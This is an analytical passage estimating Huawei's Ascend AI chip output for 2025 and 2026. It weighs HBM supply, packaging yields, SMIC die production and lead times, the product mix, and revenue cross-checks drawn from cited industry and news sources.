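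No Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of November 25, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Production that begins in November or December will supply almost no finished chips until 2027. The Substrate's forecast of 7 million stacks therefore looks much too high, and even 2 million seems unlikely. Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 950DTs is probably too high as well, at least if those chips depend on HBM3E from CXMT.

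The memory that Huawei sells under its own name may be an exception. Tom's Hardware describes it as the product of a partnership with CXMT, but Downing notes that Huawei has not named a source. Huawei could have a supply that the reports about CXMT don't cover, or it could be using foreign memory dies. Public information is too limited to say how many stacks this adds.

Any such supply does not seem to be enough. Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese companies had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs made it harder to increase production. CXMT's willingness to begin production while most of its stacks fail also suggests a severe shortage.

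### How many packages fail

CSIS's sources put the 910C's packaging yield at about 75 percent, and Epoch AI assumes 80 percent. Patel and colleagues assume packaging yields below those of leading companies such as ASE and Amkor but don't give a number. A range of 70 to 80 percent is reasonable for 2025, but no one has published measured data.

Production estimates now include the CSIS figure. The headline figure in Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* is the 750,000 chips left after those losses.

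The 910B probably has a higher yield than the 910C, which is close to two 910Bs in one package. If the two halves fail independently and each works 87 percent of the time, about 75 percent of 910Cs will work, and the 910B's yield might be close to 87 percent. Joining the halves can also cause failures, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

When packaging fails, the memory lost is worth far more than the logic dies. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $15 per GB, a 910C holds about $1,900 of memory, while its two logic dies cost roughly $340 if Huawei got 2.9 million dies for $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that packaging failures use up 1.5 million memory stacks, as many as it thinks Huawei got from smuggling in 2025. Raising the packaging yield from 75 to 80 percent would let Huawei make 65,000 more 910Cs from 10.4 million stacks.

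### Whether packaging lines have limited output

It is unclear who packages most Ascend chips. Huawei helped SJ Semiconductor become a competitive supplier, but 3DTested could not establish whether SMIC packages the chips itself or relies on companies such as JCET, China's largest packaging firm. Epoch AI names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian as experienced Chinese packaging companies, but does not say which of them work on Ascend.

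No published estimate gives the number of Ascend packages that these companies can start each month, but the production estimates imply a minimum. To finish 805,000 chips in 2025 at a packaging yield of 75 to 80 percent, Huawei's suppliers would have had to start between 1.0 and 1.1 million packages, or 84,000 to 89,000 a month. If most of the 910Cs came after May, they would have needed more capacity in the busiest months. Bernstein's estimate of 700,000 chips would require 73,000 to 78,000 a month.

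If one of those totals is right, the packaging lines could handle at least that many packages, but we can't infer how many more they could have handled. Epoch AI assumes that memory will remain the tighter limit through 2028, and acknowledges that its forecasts would become upper bounds if packaging turned out to be scarcer.

The best evidence of a packaging problem is Bloomberg's report that Huawei had trouble joining the 910C's two dies. That sounds more like poor yield or slow progress than a shortage of machines, and the improvement over the summer of 2025 is consistent with engineers learning the process. The evidence is thin, but packaging may have limited the 910C in early 2025, when Huawei still had plenty of foreign memory, and memory may have become the main limit later in the year.

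Stacking Chinese memory may put more pressure on packaging companies. Samsung and SK Hynix stack their own HBM, but Patel and colleagues write that JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack CXMT's. Wccftech reports that JCET has designed a package for HBM3E but can't manufacture it itself. A shortage of stacking capacity would appear in the data as a shortage of HBM, even if CXMT had made enough memory dies.

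### How long a chip takes to make

JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about six months to turn a blank wafer into finished dies. Packaging and assembly into a module take two more, so a 910C takes about eight months in total, according to 3DTested. At TSMC, a comparable wafer takes 90 to 100 days and advanced packaging another 30 to 60, for a total of four to five months. Tom's Hardware puts TSMC's time at about three months, but that figure may exclude packaging.

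SMIC's reliance on older lithography machines can't fully explain the delay, because TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, and much faster. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have fewer of the better DUV machines, or that its factory may be less efficient.

Production time affects how many SMIC dies can count toward a given year. The table assumes that SMIC's 7 nm capacity was 20,000 wafers a month throughout 2024 and rose steadily to 45,000 by the end of 2025. It also assumes that a tenth of the wafers went to Ascend, with 24 good dies on each.

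| Time from wafer to chip | When SMIC started the wafers for 2025 chips | Average capacity, wafers a month | Good Ascend dies for 2025 chips |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| None | January to December 2025 | 32,500 | 936,000 |
| 5 months | August 2024 to July 2025 | 24,300 | 698,000 |
| 8 months | May 2024 to April 2025 | 21,400 | 616,000 |

If production takes eight months, ignoring that delay would overstate SMIC's contribution to 2025 chips by about half. The dies not used in 2025 chips go into 2026 chips, if Huawei has memory for them. With that delay, the equipment SMIC bought in early 2025 could have added very little to that year's finished chips.

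Timing may also explain why SemiAnalysis's forecast of 1.5 million or more SMIC dies in 2025 is so much higher than the 280,000 to 770,000 that its chip estimates seem to require. According to 3DTested, SemiAnalysis expected as many as 1.2 million dies in the fourth quarter. If packaging takes two months, dies finished in November and December could not have become chips by the end of the year. If SMIC made 1.5 million dies in 2025, with 1.2 million of them spread evenly over the fourth quarter, about 700,000 would have been ready in time, which is within the required range. If the forecast is read literally, as 2.5 million dies, about 1.7 million would have been ready, far more than the chip estimates seem to require.

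JP Morgan's own forecast for 2025 was much lower, at 600,000 to 650,000 dies of about 700 mm² from Chinese factories. The bank expected 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. Both figures count dies at the wafer stage, before packaging. At a 75 percent packaging yield, the 2025 dies would be enough for 225,000 to 244,000 Ascend 910Cs, some of which Huawei would not finish until 2026. This is the outside forecast closest to the Commerce Department's ceiling of 200,000, if Commerce was counting only chips with SMIC-made dies.

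## What Huawei's sales and 2026 output show

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could not make a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and that China would make fewer than in 2025 if smuggling stopped. Three weeks later, however, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, about double its 2025 output, and 100,000 of a new chip with four dies.

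Those two products account for all 1.6 million dies in the plan (600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4). Together they total 700,000 chips, the same as the highest 2025 total consistent with Bloomberg's figures. Huawei was therefore planning to use up to 60 percent more dies than in 2025 without raising the number of chips.

Newer estimates are about twice as high, though still below the "few million" 910Cs that the White House thought possible. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and Epoch's median estimate is the same. Neither Huawei nor any research firm seems to have published a count of chips shipped so far this year, so the best evidence still comes from plans, models and sales figures.

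### Epoch AI's estimate by product

Half of the 1.5 million are Ascend 950PRs, which Huawei designed to work without HBM. That figure comes from two insiders, who said in March 2026 that Huawei aimed to ship about 750,000 that year, according to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026). They expected mass production to begin in April and full-scale shipments in the second half of the year.

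The other half, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, use HBM. The 950DT has the same logic dies as the 950PR but faster memory.

The table converts the chips into Nvidia H100 equivalents, using Epoch AI's method, and shows how much HBM they contain. The HBM figures use Epoch AI's assumption that each 950DT has 96 GB.

| Product | Source of memory | Chips | Equivalent H100s | HBM in the chips |
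|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | None |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 | 55 million GB |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 23 million GB |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 8 million GB |
| **Total for 2026** | | **1.5 million** | **880,000** | **86 million GB** |
| **Total for 2025** | | **800,000** | **530,000** | **90 million GB** |

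Epoch AI's total matches the Journal's figure, but the match is weaker support than it would be if the two were clearly independent. Epoch AI took half of its total from a Huawei plan, and the Journal's sources may have been describing the same plan.

Excluding the 950PR, Epoch AI estimates 750,000 chips with 1.5 million logic dies, close to the 700,000 chips and 1.6 million dies in the plan that Bloomberg reported. Bloomberg's sources described only two types of chip for 2026, the 910C and its successor, so they either did not know about the 950PR plan or spoke before Huawei had settled it.

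### How slower memory raised the count

By these estimates, the number of Huawei chips nearly doubles from 2025 to 2026, and the 950PR accounts for all of the growth. The total amount of HBM in the chips falls slightly. The number of chips with HBM falls from 800,000 to 750,000, and without smuggled memory it would be 520,000.

Patel and colleagues were therefore right that a shortage of HBM would hold back the chips that need it, but they underestimated how many chips Huawei could sell without it. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable, but RTHK reports that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR after testing it. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, said in April that it had worked with the 950PR for its V4 model, according to the Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*. The planned orders show that there was a market for the chip,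 but they don't prove that it is good, because Chinese companies had few alternatives.

Huawei could accept slower memory in the 950PR because it gave the chip a narrower range of work, including prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the prompt. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip reads, so slow memory does much less harm there than in the next stage, decode. During decode, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token.

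If a chip holds 80 GB of weights and must read all of them for every token, the 950PR, which reads 1.6 TB a second, needs 50 milliseconds per token and can generate at most 20 tokens a second for a single user. The 910C reads twice as fast and could generate 40, and the 950DT, at 4 TB a second, could generate 50. The 950PR has the same disadvantage in real systems, which serve many users at once and split models across chips.

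Some 950PRs may have HBM. Huawei describes the chip's memory, HiBL 1.0, as a type of HBM. Epoch AI infers that it is closer to LPDDR, partly because a purported image of the chip shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. RTHK reports that there are two versions, one with ordinary DDR memory and a more expensive one with HBM. If a fifth of the 750,000 chips had 128 GB of HBM each, they would need 19 million GB, most of what Epoch AI expects Chinese suppliers to provide for the 950DT. Huawei would then have to make fewer of its other chips.

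### What a chip count says about computing power

Epoch AI converts Ascend chips into H100 equivalents by comparing peak speeds. A 950 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and an H100 can do 1,979 trillion, so a 950 counts as half an H100. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit numbers, where an H100 can do 989 trillion. The 2026 total implies that a 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100.

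By this measure, Huawei's newer chip, the 950PR, is less powerful than the one it replaces. The number of chips rises by 88 percent from 2025 to 2026, but their total computing power rises by only 66 percent. In 2026, 950PRs make up half of the chips but provide 43 percent of the computing power and only about 31 percent of the memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read data from memory.

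The ranking depends on the workload, however. The 910C's rating implies about 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the chip runs 8-bit models at the same speed. A customer with an 8-bit model could therefore get more operations a second from a 950 than from a 910C.

Counting dies can no longer correct for the product mix, as it could in 2025, because the dies come in two designs and the chips have three different memory speeds. The 1.5 million chips would equal about 760,000 H100s if all were 950s, and almost 1.2 million if all were 910Cs.

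### Whether Huawei can reach 1.5 million

The 950DTs with Chinese memory are the most doubtful part of the estimate. Huawei scheduled the chip for the fourth quarter, and no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. Without those 240,000 chips, the total would be 1.26 million, or 1.03 million if chips with smuggled memory were also excluded.

DeepSeek's plans also suggest that the 950DT will be scarce. The company intends to install at least 160,000 of them in a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). That is at least half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so DeepSeek will probably receive many of its chips in 2027.

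The plan for the 950PR is ambitious too. To finish 750,000 between April and December, Huawei would have to average 83,000 a month, compared with about 67,000 a month for all Ascend chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei also depends more on SMIC than it did in 2025. At an 80 percent packaging yield, 750,000 950PRs and 320,000 950DTs would take about 2.7 million good dies. SMIC could make that many from 4,500 wafers a month at 50 good dies per wafer. If its newer N+3 process has twice as many defects as the older one, SMIC would need 12,400 wafers a month.

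The 910Cs would also have required dies from SMIC. At the same packaging yield, making 430,000 910Cs would take nearly 1.1 million dies. Epoch AI's figures for earlier years imply that only about 450,000 of the 2.9 million dies TSMC is thought to have made were left, so SMIC would have had to supply more than 600,000.

The 950PRs alone would require about twice as much working silicon from SMIC, by area, as 200,000 910Cs. If Huawei comes close to its plan, then either SMIC was already making more Ascend dies in 2025 than the Commerce Department's ceiling suggests, or it increased production very quickly afterward.

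The nearest thing to a shipment figure came on September 17, when rotating chairman David Wang said Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to more than 370 customers. A supernode is a group of AI chips linked closely enough to work on one task. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that Wang did not break down the shipments or say how many chips a supernode contains.

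If all 1,000 were CloudMatrix384 systems, they would contain 384,000 910Cs. *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* (Zhang, Li and Zheng, 2026) reports that Huawei's newer Atlas 950 comes in a version with 1,024 cards. A thousand of those would contain about a million chips, but Huawei introduced that system only in July, so most of the 1,000 are probably older or smaller. Wang's figure also seems to be cumulative, and it excludes chips Huawei sold in ordinary servers. It is compatible with most estimates of Huawei's output.

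### Checking the 2026 total against revenue

Around the start of May 2026, the Financial Times reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Its sources, two people with knowledge of the matter, said the forecast was based on orders Huawei had already received. Dividing $12 billion by 1.5 million chips gives $8,000 a chip.

That is low compared with reported prices. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that a 950PR sold for roughly 60,000 yuan at the start of the year and a 910C for about 90,000. By September, the 950PR cost more than 80,000 yuan and the 910C more than 110,000, and Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT. Only the cheapest 950PR, which RTHK put at about 50,000 yuan ($7,500), costs less than $8,000.

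The table shows the revenue Epoch AI's mix of chips would bring in at these prices, using the exchange rate in the Reuters story. No 950DT price has been reported for early 2026, so the table uses Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000.

| Product | Chips | Price in early 2026 | Revenue | Price in September 2026 | Revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 950PR | 750,000 | $8,900 | $6.7 billion | $11,900 | $8.9 billion |
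| 910C | 430,000 | $13,400 | $5.8 billion | $16,400 | $7.1 billion |
| 950DT | 320,000 | $20,000 | $6.4 billion | $37,300 | $11.9 billion |
| **Total** | **1.5 million** | | **$18.9 billion** | | **$27.9 billion** |

Even at the lower prices, 1.5 million chips would bring in over 50 percent more than Huawei expected. The timing of 950DT sales could explain nearly all of the gap. The 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter, so by the end of April Huawei may have had few firm orders for it, or may have expected to fill most of them in 2027. The other 1.18 million chips, the 950PRs and 910Cs, would bring in $12.5 billion, very close to the reported forecast. The 950PR accounts for 64 percent of those chips and 54 percent of their value, which fits the newspaper's statement that most orders were for the 950PR.

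The forecast was also incomplete when the Financial Times published it. The newspaper's sources said revenue could rise if Huawei increased production faster than planned, and prices have gone up since. Full-year revenue could therefore exceed $12 billion even if Huawei ships far fewer than 1.5 million chips.

Huawei's own use of its chips would widen the gap between production and sales. If it kept 200,000 chips, twice what it reportedly reserved in 2025, out of the 1.5 million in 2026, the $12 billion would come from the other 1.3 million, at about $9,200 each.

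Large customers may also pay less than the reported prices, and some of what they pay may not go to Huawei. If the prices include China's 13 percent value-added tax, for example, Huawei's revenue from the full mix at early 2026 prices would be $16.7 billion.

Huawei may instead have expected to sell fewer chips. Its forecast revenue of $12 billion would equal sales of about 950,000 chips at $12,600 each, the average early 2026 price for the full mix, or about 1.35 million if every chip were a 950PR at $8,900. The forecast therefore fits sales of roughly 1 to 1.3 million chips better than 1.5 million, though it doesn't rule out higher production.

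### Checking the 2025 estimates against revenue

The $7.5 billion for 2025 is a similar check on that year's estimates. The table values each 910C at $13,400, its price at the start of 2026, and each 910B at half that, since it has half the logic dies and half the memory. Actual prices in 2025 may have been different.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910Bs | 910Cs | Implied revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | $9.8 billion |
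| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | $9.4 billion |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | $7.0 billion |
| Bloomberg | up to 400,000 | 300,000 | up to $6.7 billion |
| Early plan for 400,000 chips | 300,000 | 100,000 | $3.4 billion |
| Commerce ceiling, if all 910Cs | 0 | 200,000 | $2.7 billion |

The reported revenue is closest to what Bernstein's estimate implies. This is some evidence that Huawei sold fewer 910Cs than SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI believe. But the SemiAnalysis estimate would also imply about $7.5 billion in revenue if Huawei kept 100,000 910Cs for itself and the price includes value-added tax.

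The two lowest estimates fit Huawei's revenue much less well. To earn $7.5 billion from 200,000 chips, Huawei would have had to charge $37,500 for each, nearly three times the price of a 910C. The Commerce figure is therefore very unlikely to cover all the chips Huawei sold in 2025, unless the revenue includes a lot of other equipment. It could still be right for chips with SMIC-made dies alone.

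### What Huawei says about supply and sales

Eric Xu, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, acknowledged in September 2026 that the company lacked the production capacity to meet demand even in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian account of his remarks based on a story in The Register, adds that Huawei was supplying only a limited number of customers abroad. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) also reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference that supply could not keep up.

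Xu's statement makes sales a better guide to production. If customers want more chips than Huawei can make, it is unlikely to have many unsold chips, so weak demand probably doesn't explain the gap between $12 billion and the value of 1.5 million chips. His comment about foreign customers also suggests that counting only shipments within China would miss few sales.

But demand could exceed supply whether Huawei was making 500,000 chips or 2 million, so a shortage does not show how many it makes. Xu cited capacity but did not say what was scarce. Huawei blamed tight component supply when it raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, according to The Straits Times, and Reuters' sources attributed the higher prices to HBM. This suggests that memory is a large part of the problem, at least for the 950DT. Huawei also has a reason to emphasize scarcity when it is raising prices.

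Xu also said that Ascend was outselling Nvidia's chips in China, but conceded that reliable market-share data were hard to collect. He gave no numbers, and ServerNews does not make clear whether he meant revenue or chips. His claim is plausible because Nvidia was selling so little there. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said earlier in the year, "In China, we have now dropped to zero," according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia later shipped small batches of H200s to the region, but these brought in less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the quarter.

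Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips worldwide in 2026. One percent of that is 59,000, but 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue could represent more H200s, because they are older and probably cheaper than most of what Nvidia sells. Huawei could outsell Nvidia in China by a wide margin with only 200,000 chips a year.

Huawei would need to sell more if foreign companies have kept as much of the market as TrendForce expects. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's June forecast that Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers would have 21 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34 percent in 2025. TrendForce expected Chinese chip suppliers to have 56 percent and chips designed by Chinese internet companies to make up the other 23 percent. On those figures, Huawei could be ahead of Nvidia with less than half of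 the Chinese suppliers' share.
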